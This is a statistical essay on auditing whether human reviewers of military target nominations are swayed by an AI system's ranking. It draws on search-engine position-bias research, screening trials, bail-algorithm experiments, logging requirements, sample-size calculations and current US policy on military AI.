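Google Drive was a harder test because its two rankers were so similar. They gave the same top five results for 75 percent of the 877,689 searches, and about three-quarters of the results on the remaining pages stayed in place. Only the results that moved, about 6 percent of the total, contributed to the estimates. Most of these moved a single place, with 92,343 cases of movement between fourth and fifth place but only 244 between first and fifth. The estimates still closely matched those from a swap experiment, although Google had run that experiment at another time and with a different ranker.

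Because long moves were scarce, the team fitted all pairs of ranks jointly. In simulations, multiplying the ratios for neighboring ranks instead required at least ten times as much data to reach the same accuracy.

A single set of propensities can also hide differences between kinds of search. Fang and colleagues continued the arXiv experiment until December 2018 and separated searches that used logical operators, such as AND and OR, from simpler ones. People who made simple searches went further down the list, perhaps because they were exploring a subject rather than looking up a particular paper. In a target queue, propensities averaged over fixed and moving targets might not fit either kind.

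### Predicting relevance instead

Harvesting doesn't work for a company that has only one ranker. Wang and colleagues tried to estimate position propensities from such a company's ordinary clicks by also predicting how relevant each result was. They used *expectation-maximization* (EM), a standard way of fitting a model when some data is missing. Here the missing data is whether the user looked at a result they didn't click.

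The calculation starts with a guess at each position's propensity and each result's relevance. In the earlier example, where result B was in second place, 28 of the 88 users who didn't click had looked at it, so the analyst counts each missing click as a 32 percent chance (28 / 88) that the user looked. Another 18 would have clicked if they had looked, so each missing click also counts as a 20 percent chance (18 / 88) that the result was relevant but unseen.

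The analyst then treats these chances as data. The new propensity for a position is the average chance that users looked there. For relevance, the standard version of EM averages over every appearance of the same result for the same search. This is impossible in email, where a message may get only one click in its lifetime. Wang and colleagues instead fitted a regression that predicts relevance from recorded features of the search and the message. The two steps repeat until the estimates stabilize, which took about ten rounds.

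The method assumes that the recorded features capture relevance, and that results with similar features appear in different positions. In the original tests, with about 4 million searches a week, its estimates were fairly close to those from the swap experiments. But Agarwal and colleagues found its estimates substantially inaccurate on their Google Drive data. They blame the relevance model, since predicting relevance accurately is as hard as building a good search engine.

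Wang and colleagues also tried the simpler approach of predicting clicks from position and all the other features together. On the file-storage data, this fitted the clicks slightly better than EM did. But when they removed position and used the rest of the model to rank results, it did 3 percent worse than a model that had ignored position. So a model can predict responses well and still misestimate how much position contributes to them.

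### LinkedIn's objection, and its remedy

Friedberg, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Estimation of Position Bias in Recommender Systems Using Marketplace Instruments*, raise a different objection to methods like intervention harvesting. LinkedIn usually changed its ranker because it had improved its predictions of relevance, so a new ranker puts different kinds of items in the top places. Friedberg and colleagues doubt that weighting can adjust for differences between the items that nobody recorded.

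The objection is weaker if the company assigned the rankers at random and the analyst can work out both rankings. Group X in the example then contains nominations that both versions treated the same way, and chance alone decided which of them reviewers saw near the top. The objection is stronger when one ranker simply replaced another, or when the analyst knows only average positions. A better ranker might raise an advertisement's clicks without changing its average position, by showing it higher to people who want the product and lower to everyone else.

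LinkedIn runs at least 50 ranking tests a year on its advertisements alone, so the researchers could choose one that avoids the problem. They looked for an *instrumental variable*, something that moves items up or down but affects responses in no other way. To find one, they used tests that concerned the other side of the market. For advertisements, they chose a test of automatic bidding, which changed what advertisers offered to pay but not LinkedIn's prediction of who would click. For the page that suggests people to connect with, they chose a test that changed how the system predicted whether the recipient would accept an invitation and how much weight it gave to each of its predictions.

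The estimated effect of position is the test's effect on responses divided by its effect on position, much like the calculation for adjusted scores in the previous section. If a test moves an item up by 5 places on average and the click rate rises by 1 percentage point, the estimate is 0.2 percentage points per place.

| | Gain from moving up one place, using the test | Same gain from an ordinary regression |
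|---|---|---|
| Clicks on one large advertising campaign | 0.07 points | 0.04 points |
| Invitations to a suggested contact | 3.8 to 6.3 points | 0.5 points |

The advertising figure is about 12 percent of the campaign's estimated base click rate of 0.58 percent. Its standard error was 0.03 percentage points, so the true gain could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate.

In both cases, the ordinary regression gave a smaller effect than the test did, even though the regression controlled for LinkedIn's own prediction of interest. The opposite happened with Expedia's hotels, so an auditor can't treat an estimate from ordinary records as an upper limit.

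The method has serious limits. The bidding test had no clear effect on the position of 13 of the 30 most-viewed campaigns, so the method could not produce a reliable estimate for them. The model also assumes that moving down one place always has the same effect. In the simplest version of the model for invitations, the chance of an invitation starts at about 19 percent and falls by 3.8 points per place, which would bring it to zero by about the sixth place.

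Friedberg and colleagues compare their 12 percent with an unpublished cutoff study by Hermle and Martini, in which moving an advertisement from second place to first raised clicks by 51 percent. They argue that position matters more when items are nearly tied. But first place may also matter more than the average place in a feed, and their model can't show this.

A military would need a change that moved nominations up or down the ranking for reasons irrelevant to approval. A new formula for the nearest aircraft's flying time might qualify, if reviewers judge only the evidence and the expected harm. A change in how the software recognizes launchers in satellite images would not qualify, because the information that changed a nomination's rank could also persuade the reviewer.

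### Many explanations for the same record

Harvesting, regression and instruments all look for similar items at different ranks. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, explain what goes wrong without them. They study a model that is popular in industry and easy to adapt to approvals:

logit P(approval) = position term + merit term

The *logit* of a probability P is ln(P / (1 − P)), the natural logarithm of the odds. It is zero at 50 percent, positive above that and negative below. In this model, the approval rate stays between 0 and 100 percent however large the two terms are, so it can't reach 108 percent as it did in the position-based model.

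Suppose reviewers have decided on many nominations of two kinds. Kind A always appears at rank 1, and reviewers approve 90 percent, a logit of 2.20. Kind B always appears at rank 2, and they approve 60 percent, a logit of 0.41. With the position term for rank 1 set to zero, all of these explanations fit perfectly.

| Position term for rank 2 | Merit term for A | Merit term for B | Predicted approval of B at rank 1 |
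|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | 0.41 | 60% |
| −0.90 | 2.20 | 1.31 | 79% |
| −1.79 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 90% |
| +1.00 | 2.20 | −0.59 | 36% |

In the first row, rank has no effect and A is better. In the third, A and B are equally good and rank explains the entire gap. In the last, being ranked second helps. Infinitely many other combinations also fit, because adding any number to the position term and subtracting it from B's merit term leaves the prediction at 60 percent. With a million more decisions, we could measure the 90 and the 60 more precisely, but we still couldn't rule out any row.

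Suppose B sometimes appears at rank 1, and reviewers approve 75 percent of B files there, a logit of 1.10. B's merit is the same at both ranks, so the position term for rank 2 must be 0.41 − 1.10 = −0.69. The model can then predict that reviewers would approve 82 percent of A at rank 2, where A has never appeared. That prediction relies on the position term being the same for both kinds, and it might not be. In the earlier example, moving from the bottom to the top raises the logit by 0.7 for strong files and by 1.25 for borderline ones.

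### Connecting the ranks

Items don't have to appear at every rank. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Matters*, proved a condition for the position-based model, and Hager and colleagues extended it to the logit version. The condition uses a graph with a dot for each rank and a line between two dots if at least one item has appeared at both ranks. The position and merit terms are identified, apart from the choice of a zero point, if and only if the lines connect all the dots, directly or through other dots. For example, if some items link ranks 1 and 2 and others link ranks 2 and 3, an auditor can also compare ranks 1 and 3.

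Suppose a queue holds 200 nominations, and every software update has rearranged nominations within the top 100 and within the bottom 100 but never moved one between the two halves. The dots then form two unconnected groups. An auditor could learn how rank 3 compares with rank 90, but not how either compares with rank 150.

Intervention harvesting can meet this condition even when each nomination appears only once, because it compares groups of nominations. Nominations that could have been at rank 3 or rank 150, depending on the ranker, connect those two ranks. Each appeared at only one of them, but the choice of ranker made the group at rank 3 and the group at rank 150 equally good on average. If the condition instead required individual nominations to appear at more than one rank, it would rule out nearly every target queue.

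Hager and colleagues also prove that similar items can take the place of identical ones. This requires files with nearly the same recorded features to appear at different ranks, and merit to change smoothly with those features. If L is the most that the merit term can change per unit of difference in the features, two explanations that fit equally well can disagree about the gap between two position terms by at most

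2 × L × (difference between the files)

Suppose a file at rank 10 and a file at rank 90 differ by 0.1 on an evidence scale, and L is 0.5. With enough data, the disagreement is at most 0.1, or about 2 percentage points at an approval rate of 75 percent. If the most similar files differ by 2 units, the disagreement could be as large as 2, more than the gap between A and B.

Adding features to the log makes close matches harder to find, because two files that agree on three features will often differ when thirty are compared. Recording more influences besides rank creates a similar problem. Hager and colleagues give the example of five positions, three types of content and two types of device, which make 30 combinations that all need to be connected. Including reviewers and shifts would multiply the combinations in the same way.

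### Why a better ranker can make the answer worse

Several studies had found that models of this kind get worse as the ranker that produced the data gets better. Hager and colleagues show that the ranker does no harm if the model is right and its terms are identified. It does harm when the merit model is wrong and the ranker consistently puts the cases that model gets wrong in particular positions.

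In the earlier example of unrecorded image quality, reviewers ignored rank but approved 90 percent of the 100 nominations with clear images and 50 percent of the 100 with blurred ones. The size of the false effect of rank depends on how well the machine's ranking separates clear images from blurred ones.

| Clear images in the top half, out of 100 | Top half approved | Bottom half approved | False effect of rank |
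|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 58% | 82% | −24 points |
| 50 | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| 60 | 74% | 66% | 8 points |
| 80 | 82% | 58% | 24 points |
| 100 | 90% | 50% | 40 points |

The machine in the first row ranks nominations backward, and its error is as large as that of the machine in the fourth row. Uneven placement therefore causes the error, whether the ranker is good or bad. Hager and colleagues found the same in simulations based on 31,531 searches from Bing. Hiding 36 of the 136 recorded features from the model distorted the position terms, and the distortion grew as the ranking became less random. The distortion was just as strong when they put the least relevant results first.

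They also tested a partial remedy, which gives more weight to items that appeared in positions where the ranker rarely puts them. This removed the error caused by the ranker but not the merit model's own error. It had no effect when the ranker always produced the same order, because no item ever appeared in an unusual position.

### When position changes the judgment

The methods from web search mostly treat position as a question of whether anyone looks. But the Cornell researchers already suspected that students clicked Google's first result partly because they trusted Google. Search researchers call this *trust bias*. Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020), in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work*, describe it with the equation

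P(click) = p(k) × [e⁺(k) × r + e⁻(k) × (1 − r)]

As before, p(k) is the propensity of position k and r is the result's relevance. The new terms are the chances that a result the user has examined *seems* relevant, e⁺(k) if it is relevant and e⁻(k) if it isn't. Trust raises e⁻(k) near the top of the page, so people click more of the wrong results there. The equation simplifies to a straight line in r:

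P(click) = α(k) × r + β(k)

The usual correction for position divides clicks by p(k) to make up for clicks missed because nobody looked. Vardasbi and colleagues prove that no reweighting of this kind can correct for trust, because trust adds clicks that shouldn't be there. They instead subtract β(k) and then divide by α(k). In experiments with simulated clicks, this brought the learned ranking closer to the best possible one than earlier methods had.

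Trust probably matters more than attention in a target queue where reviewers must open every file. Suppose reviewers approve 95 percent of valid nominations at any position, but approve 45 percent of invalid ones at the top and 15 percent at the bottom. Then α rises from 0.50 at the top to 0.80 at the bottom, while β falls from 0.45 to 0.15.

| Share of nominations that are valid | Approved at the top | Approved at the bottom | Rank dependence |
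|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| 80% | 85% | 79% | 6 points |
| 50% | 70% | 55% | 15 points |
| 0% | 45% | 15% | 30 points |

The correction recovers the share of valid nominations from either column. In the second row, (0.85 − 0.45) / 0.50 and (0.79 − 0.15) / 0.80 both equal 0.8. But finding α and β requires knowing whether each of at least some nominations was valid.

An auditor wants to measure the effect of trust that a search company wants to remove when estimating relevance. The auditor can do so by comparing approval rates, without knowing α or β. The table also shows why one overall figure could be misleading. If 80 percent of nominations are valid, rank dependence is only 6 points, but all 6 come from invalid nominations that reviewers approve because of their rank.

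### Newer work on real logs

Recent studies have had difficulty finding suitable real data. *A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias in Learning to Rank* (2025) uses one of the best sources, a collection of real clicks from the Chinese search engine Baidu that comes with separate relevance judgments. Researchers can check their corrections against those judgments, but a target queue normally has no equivalent.

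*Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2025) studies users who differ in how strongly position affects them. The study had to simulate their clicks because even the Baidu data don't identify users. An approval record that doesn't identify reviewers would have the same gap.

Companies also limit live experiments. *LLMs for estimating positional bias in logged interaction data* (2025) notes that companies may schedule them months ahead, and explores whether large language models could estimate the effect of position from existing logs. A language model might help an auditor by assessing the evidence in each file. But its assessments would be another merit model, and if their errors were related to rank, they would produce the same false effects as the missing image quality.

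Most methods report a single value for each position, even when many values explain the clicks equally well. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis, 2026) gives a range of plausible values for each position and each item. An auditor should want that range, but a narrow one wouldn't prove that the data had ruled out other values. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis acknowledge that, in theory, their procedure can shrink the range to a single point simply because that point fits the data best, but they defend it as a useful approximation.

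### Nominations that appear once

Intervention harvesting suits an approval record best if the organization can rerun its old software on the original inputs. The ideal data come from a period when the organization randomly assigned batches to two versions of the software, as in the admissions experiment. Most organizations will have only ordinary updates. Each update provides only one before-and-after comparison, however many nominations it covers, and something else may have changed in the same week. An auditor should therefore repeat the calculation for several updates and distrust an effect that appears with only one.

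If the old software no longer runs, the auditor can use LinkedIn's method, which requires only the date of a suitable change and the positions before and after it. It requires far more cases, though, because it uses only the average movement. Suppose a change moves one category of nominations up by 20 places and the approval rate rises by 2 percentage points, with a margin of error of 3. The estimate is 0.1 points per place, but the interval runs from −0.05 to 0.25.

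EM is of little use here, because it estimates whether people looked at items that got no response, and reviewers respond to every nomination. An organization worried that reviewers approve files without opening them can log when each file is opened. An analyst who used EM and assumed that reviewers had examined everything would set every position's propensity to 1, and would find no rank dependence even in a reviewer who always followed the machine.

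An organization that has never changed its ranking software has only the logit model and the features it recorded. Comparing similar files at different ranks could in principle identify the effect of rank, but only if the log records everything about merit that influenced both the machine and the reviewer. The log in the image example doesn't, so a larger sample would only make the false 24-point effect look more certain.

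## The records an audit needs, and how many

Even when random draws or software updates vary the order, an audit depends on what the log contains for each nomination and how many nominations there are.

### What to store

| Field | What fails without it |
|---|---|
| Score, rank, tier and display order, as the reviewer saw them | Any estimate of rank dependence, because the stored rank may not be the one on the screen |
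| Model version and its inputs | Rerunning old software to find nominations that could have had another rank |
| How the order was chosen, with the probability of any random draw | Weighting the comparison correctly, and the permutation test described below |
| Evidence available at the time | Comparing similar files, and asking someone else to judge the same file |
| Reviewer and session | Results for single reviewers, and allowance for strict and lenient days |
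| Opening and decision times | Telling unopened files from rejected ones, and reconstructing the actual reading order |
| Decision and reason | Telling rejections on the evidence from rejections for lack of aircraft |
| Later changes to the decision | Seeing the first reviewer's judgment before a supervisor altered it |
| Outcome | Finding out whether approvals that depended on rank were mistakes |

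A log can have all these fields and still mislead if something overwrites them later. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes a Microsoft system that makes choices such as which article to put at the top of a news site. When it makes a choice, the system immediately records the situation, the choice and its probability, then adds the result later.

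To see how much logging errors matter, the team introduced errors into a day of data from the MSN news site, then used the data to predict how well a new way of choosing articles would do. With intact data, the prediction came within 5 percent of the result on held-back data. Overriding a tenth of the choices without updating the recorded probabilities made the prediction wrong by a factor of 3. The error grew to a factor of 8.7 when the team instead added information that was available only after each choice.

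Those factors apply to clicks on news articles, but both errors could easily happen in a target queue. A supervisor might drag a nomination to the top by hand while the log keeps the machine's rank. Analysts might keep adding images to a file after it is approved, which would create the same hindsight problem as the changing records at the child-abuse hotline.

Some of what influences a decision never enters the file. In Dane County, Wisconsin, court staff gave a judge a risk score and a bail recommendation only if the case number ended in an even digit, which made the assignment practically random. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) analyzed 1,891 of these cases in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. The judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident and sometimes heard about the arrestee's job and family, none of which the researchers could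 see. Their estimate of the score's overall effect was still unbiased, because the two groups of cases were alike on average. But the missing information could bias their separate estimates for arrestees with different underlying risks, so they tested how far it could change those results. Target reviewers could at least tick a box when they relied on something outside the file.

The log must record both the order the software assigned and the order the reviewer followed. In the English screening trial, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues planned to analyze cases by assigned order and use the actual order only to measure departures from it. The actual order can mislead because a reviewer who leaves doubtful files until last will approve fewer towards the end even if position has no effect. The assigned order stays random whatever the reviewer does, but using it will underestimate the effect of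 position if reviewers often ignore it.

### Rejected or never reached

The main advantage of approvals over clicks, that rejections are visible, disappears if the log says only "approved" or "not approved".

A reviewer might approve 80 percent of nominations at every rank and finish 150 of the 200 in the queue before the shift ends.

| | Top half | Bottom half |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 80 | 40 |
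| Rejected | 20 | 10 |
| Never reached | 0 | 50 |
| Approved, out of all nominations | 80% | 40% |
| Approved, out of those decided | 80% | 80% |

Counting the 50 unreached nominations as rejections makes a reviewer who ignores rank appear to have a rank effect of 40 percentage points. Rank did affect those 50, since some would have been approved if they had been higher on the list. But that effect comes from a shortage of reviewing time, so the organization should report it separately, as the chance of getting a decision (100 percent in the top half and 50 percent in the bottom half).

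Recommendation logs record neither exposure nor relevance, as *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback* (2019) explains, so researchers have to estimate which items each user saw. In *Modeling User Exposure in Recommendation*, Liang, McInerney and colleagues (2015) infer exposure partly from how much the user would probably have liked the item. For a target queue, a recorded opening time is better evidence that the reviewer saw an item.

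Leaving out the unreached nominations is safe only if reviewers go down the list in order. If half the files are strong, with a 96 percent chance of approval, and half are borderline, with a 64 percent chance, the average is 80 percent. A reviewer who handles the strong files in the bottom half first and then runs out of time will have a 96 percent approval rate there, and will seem to favor the bottom of the list by 16 points. An auditor can spot this by checking whether the opened files near the end have unopened files between them.

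### A second opinion without the rank

Merit isn't directly observed, but new reviewers can estimate it in a blind re-review. The organization gives them the original files for a sample of approved and rejected nominations, and withholds the rank, score, tier and first decision.

Hiding the first reader's decision seems to make the second reader less likely to agree with a recall. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, used data on 1.1 million women from the English trial. For women attending their first screening, if the first reader wanted a recall, the second reader agreed 74.7 percent of the time when the first decision was visible and 69.8 percent when it was hidden. If the first reader didn't want a recall, hiding the decision made almost no difference. But the hiding was not assigned at random, and first readers, who had no earlier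 decision to see, also recalled fewer women in the hidden group. The two groups therefore differed in other ways, so the 5-point gap is only suggestive.

The rank can also influence re-reviewers through the file. *Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible* describes a committee that doesn't know which treatment a patient had but relies on a summary written by someone who does. Similarly, an analyst who knows that a target ranks third may describe it more confidently than a target ranked 150th, so re-reviewers should get the underlying images and reports as well as the summary.

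They shouldn't know how the strike turned out, either. *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* describes an experiment in which 62 supervisors of trainee family doctors marked diagnostic decisions out of 10. The case descriptions came in two versions that differed only in a final sentence saying whether the patient did well or badly. The average mark was 6.26 after a good outcome and 5.25 after a bad one.

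Even good blind reviewers disagree. Quinn and colleagues found that two screening readers who couldn't see each other's decisions disagreed about 6.4 percent of women at a first screening and 2.8 percent at later ones. Such disagreement limits how much a re-review can help with a record whose order nobody randomized. In the earlier example of unrecorded image quality, the false effect of rank was 24 points, and a log with one wrong entry in five reduced it only to 18. If three re-reviewers each misjudge one file in five, independently, their majority vote is wrong about 10 percent of the time and leaves a false effect of 12 points. With five re-reviewers, the false effect falls to 7 points. Real re-reviewers share training and the same faulty intelligence, so their errors won't be independent and the improvement will be smaller.

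Blind re-review is more useful alongside a random order. Randomizing the order balances merit across ranks on average, and the re-review helps show whether the effect of rank comes from strong files or borderline ones.

Auditors will probably want to report how often the reviewers agreed. The usual statistic, Cohen's kappa, is a bad choice because it depends heavily on how common the positive decision is. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 1 for perfect agreement. If two target reviewers each approve 97 percent of nominations and agree on 95 percent of them, kappa is 0.14. If they each approve half and agree just as often, it is 0.90. Quinn and colleagues got about 0.62 for both first and later screenings, even though readers disagreed more than twice as often at first screenings. The plain percentage, with the four counts behind it, is easier to interpret.

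### Outcomes that only approvals have

An audit needs the re-review to judge merit because usually nobody finds out later whether a rejected target was valid, just as nobody knew how the detained defendants would have behaved if released. Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes it as common well beyond criminal justice.

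A shuffled queue might have 80 valid nominations out of 100 in each half. In the top half, the reviewer approves all 80 valid nominations and 15 of the 20 invalid ones. In the bottom half, the reviewer is in a stricter mood and approves 60 valid nominations and 2 invalid ones. Among approved nominations, 84 percent in the top half prove valid (80 / 95), compared with 97 percent in the bottom half (60 / 62). An auditor who had only the outcomes of approved nominations would think the bottom half had better nominations, even though the two halves were equally good.

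Filling in the missing outcomes takes strong assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gets a single answer only by assuming that, among cases with the same recorded features, the decision is unrelated to the outcome, and that every kind of case has some chance of being observed. A reviewer who uses unlogged information breaks the first assumption. Without such assumptions, an audit can only give a range. If reviewers approve 800 of 1,000 nominations and 720 prove valid, the valid share of all 1,000 could range from 72 percent (no rejected nomination was valid) to 92 percent (all 200 were).

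For targets, even approved ones may lack outcomes. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, describes diverting aircraft from lower-priority targets to newly found ones, and states that assessment after a strike may lag because it requires collecting and processing more intelligence. Outcomes are therefore most likely to be missing for low-ranked targets, which is the worst pattern for an audit of rank. Damage assessment may also show that a building collapsed but not who was using it.

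Random assignment gets around part of the problem. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used the Dane County experiment to show that researchers can measure the *change* in a judge's errors without knowing the total number of errors. Applied to targets, it would work like this, with 1,000 nominations randomly assigned to each column:

| | Scores shown | Scores hidden |
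|---|---|---|
| Approved | 800 | 750 |
| Approved and valid | 720 | 700 |
| Approved and invalid | 80 | 50 |
| Valid but rejected | N − 720 | N − 700 |

The number of valid nominations, N, is unknown, but randomization makes it about the same in both columns, so it cancels when the columns are subtracted. Showing the scores therefore led to 30 more wrong approvals and 20 fewer wrong rejections per 1,000. The method requires an outcome for every approved target, and the people assessing outcomes must not be influenced by whether the reviewer saw a score. In Dane County, the recommendations didn't significantly improve the judge's accuracy.

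The screening researchers solved this more simply by using the women's later diagnoses. A military could do something similar by continuing to collect intelligence on a random sample of rejected nominations.

### How many nominations

An audit has two main ways to go wrong. It can report an effect that doesn't exist, and by convention researchers accept a 5 percent risk of that. It can also miss a real effect, and they usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting the smallest one they care about, which is called 80 percent *power*. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give the number needed in each of the two groups, or *arms*:

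m = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [P₁(1 − P₁) + P₂(1 − P₂)] / (P₁ − P₂)² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

P₁ and P₂ are the approval rates in the two arms. The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent risk and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. The last bracket, called the *design effect*, equals 1 if each nomination gets its own random draw. For a fall in approval from 80 to 75 percent, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.3475 / 0.0025, or about 1,090 nominations per arm.

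Some changes, such as hiding all the scores, apply to a whole session. Decisions in the same session aren't independent, so each extra one adds less information and the audit needs more nominations. The design effect, 1 + (n − 1)ρ, is the factor by which the required number grows, where n is the number of nominations in a session and ρ is the correlation between decisions within it. With sessions of 40 nominations and a correlation of 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.02 = 1.78, and the audit needs about 1,940 nominations per arm, or 49 sessions.

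| Fall in approval rate | Per arm, separate draws | Per arm, whole sessions of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% to 70% | 290 | 520 |
| 80% to 75% | 1,090 | 1,940 |
| 80% to 77.5% | 4,200 | 7,470 |
| 80% to 79% | 25,600 | 45,500 |

Halving the effect to be detected roughly quadruples the number of nominations needed. If each target were one nomination, two arms of 1,940 nominations each would take less than two weeks to fill at the Iran campaign's average of about 340 targets a day. Detecting a 1-point effect would take 91,000 nominations, about seven times the number of targets in the whole campaign.

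The correlation of 0.02 is a guess, and raising it to 0.05 increases the number needed per arm from 1,940 to 3,220. The English screening trial used 0.002 for cancers detected, which added only about 9 percent to its sample, but approvals probably depend more on the reviewer's mood. An organization can estimate the correlation from its own past sessions or, as Rutterford and colleagues mention, use the first part of the study as a pilot. They also note that assuming equal sessions underestimates the sample needed when session sizes vary. If half the sessions have 20 nominations and half have 60, the average session size is still 40, but averaged over nominations it is 50. This raises the design effect to 1.98 and the number per arm to 2,160.

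A shuffled queue needs fewer records because every session has its own top and bottom half. When a reviewer is stricter one day, approvals fall in both halves, so most of the difference between sessions cancels when the halves are compared. The figure of 1,090 is about right in this case.

An audit can meet the target and still give an imprecise estimate. In Dane County, with roughly 1,900 cases, seeing the recommendation made the judge agree with it 5.6 percentage points more often. The standard error was 2.0, so the 95 percent interval ran from about 2 to 10 points.

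Individual reviewers are much harder to assess. If 20 reviewers share the 2,180 nominations of a shuffled-queue audit, each decides 109, or about 55 per arm. The audit would then reliably detect only a drop in one person's approval rate from 80 to about 56 percent, or more. To detect a 5-point effect in one reviewer, that reviewer would have to decide all 2,180 nominations, which would take 55 working days at 40 a day.

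### Testing by reshuffling

The sample-size formula relies on an approximation that works for large samples. If the organization randomized the order, it can avoid this approximation with a *permutation test*, which uses the random draw itself. *Randomization Inference* (2024) gives the general principle of recalculating the result for every rearrangement that would have been equally likely if there were no effect.

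Suppose a reviewer sees eight nominations in random order, approves the first four and rejects the last four. If order has no effect on the decisions, the reviewer would have approved the same four wherever they appeared. There are 70 equally likely ways to choose which four nominations come first, and only one puts all the approved nominations there. The chance of this result is 1 in 70, or 1.4 percent, and it doubles to 2.9 percent if the auditor would also have counted the opposite pattern. Longer sessions have too many arrangements to list, so a computer shuffles the positions within each session several thousand times and counts how often the gap in approval rates between early and late positions is at least as large as the one observed.

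The test checks whether order had any effect, which could include the influence of the previous decision. Estimating the size of the effect is a separate task. *Causal Inference with Ranking Data* (2022), which studies candidates' positions on ballots, explains that randomizing the order lets researchers measure the effect of each position, averaged over every arrangement of the other candidates. For targets, that average describes a shuffled queue and may differ somewhat from the effect in the machine's own order.

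The computer must reshuffle only what the organization randomized. Zhang and Zhao (2022), in *What is a randomization test?*, illustrate this with an Australian hospital trial that withdrew weekend services such as physiotherapy from six wards, one a month, in random order. Six wards have 720 possible orders, so the test can't give a probability below 1 in 720, or 0.0014, however many patients there are. Reshuffling the patients' wards or months of admission as well usually gave far smaller probabilities, but the trial hadn't randomized those. The smaller figures therefore relied on an assumption that was probably false, because the wards had different specialties.

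An audit that hides the scores in three of six sessions can't produce a p-value below 5 percent, even with 240 decisions in the log, because there are only 20 ways to choose the three sessions. If nobody randomized the order, reshuffling the ranks tests only whether rank and approval are associated, and merit alone would cause that.

### Too many tests

If 20 reviewers all ignore rank and an auditor tests each at the 5 percent level, the chance that at least one will appear to depend on rank is 64 percent (1 − 0.95²⁰). Testing each reviewer at five tier cutoffs makes 100 tests, of which five are expected to be false alarms. A reviewer could lose their post because of a false alarm.

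The simplest protection against false positives from multiple tests is to divide the 5 percent significance level by the number of tests. With 20 reviewers, each result must reach the 0.25 percent level, which raises the number of records needed per arm for each reviewer from 1,090 to about 2,080. It is usually better to use one test of all reviewers together as the main result, and to treat a suspicious individual result as a reason to collect new data on that reviewer.

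Correcting for the number of tests doesn't help if nobody knows how many the auditor tried. In the hospital trial, the valid test gave a probability of 0.083 with a simple difference in averages and 0.004 after adjustment for the ward. Both calculations are legitimate, and the second is more precise, but an auditor who chose between them after seeing the results could report whichever conclusion suited the organization. The auditor could also influence the result by deciding after the fact where the top of the list ends, whether a hold counts as a rejection, which sessions to exclude and when to stop collecting data.

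The auditor should therefore write these choices down before looking at any decisions, and give the document to someone outside the reviewing unit. The English screening trial is a good model. The team submitted the trial to a public register in October 2012, before it began, with cancer detection as the main outcome. The protocol also listed the groups to analyze separately, including women at the very beginning or end of a batch, and left the details to a written plan that a steering committee had to approve.

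## Running the audit on a target approval process

A military can audit its target queue in four ways. It can analyze any log it already has, ask people to review old nominations again in shuffled order, vary the ranking in exercises, or shuffle part of the live queue. Each is more intrusive than the one before, so it makes sense to start with the log.

### What the rules require

Public US rules deal mostly with testing the technology and much less with recording what reviewers do with it. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapon systems, requires realistic testing and designs that let people "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". But it covers only weapon systems, which arguably excludes software that just ranks nominations for a person to approve.

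In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. That period ended in early September, as the Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate* noted that week. By early December no new version seemed to be public, though one may exist. The memorandum also orders standard methods for testing AI but contains no rule on logging reviewers' decisions.

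Kane and Chaudhry add that the memorandum names no office to make sure AI systems are reliable and lawful. They also describe a Pentagon board that can waive testing requirements not set by statute. If an audit of reviewers counted as testing, the board could presumably waive the audit too, unless Congress required it by law.

Congress has been working on such a law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a Senate committee's draft of the annual defense bill would require systems to keep records of target selection data and logic, and would create a repository for failures and near misses. A separate Senate bill, S. 4682 (GovInfo), would add "human operator actions" to the records, in enough detail for a review after an attack. Such records could still leave out the display order, because checking whether one strike was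 lawful doesn't require it.

The House draft is broader. It would require guidelines for AI that supports, recommends or materially influences decisions on the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The guidelines would clearly cover a ranked target queue, but they would not necessarily require a log. On October 22, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to put strong protections in the bill.

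NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the bill doesn't specify what human judgment would look like. Rank dependence could help define it, because to the extent that a reviewer's approvals change with the order of the list, the reviewer isn't judging the evidence.

Other countries' rules don't obviously fill the gap. Britain and the other parties to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, must determine whether a new weapon or method of warfare would be lawful, but the article requiring this doesn't mention logs of individual approvals. The EU's AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems but excludes systems used only for military purposes.

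### What outsiders could infer from Somalia

People outside the military have to work from data on the strikes. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the civilian-harm monitor Airwars and the news site The Intercept, compares US strikes in Somalia before and after December 2017, when Maven's image-recognition software arrived there. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) relays the main figures, from which the deaths per strike in the table are calculated.

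| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
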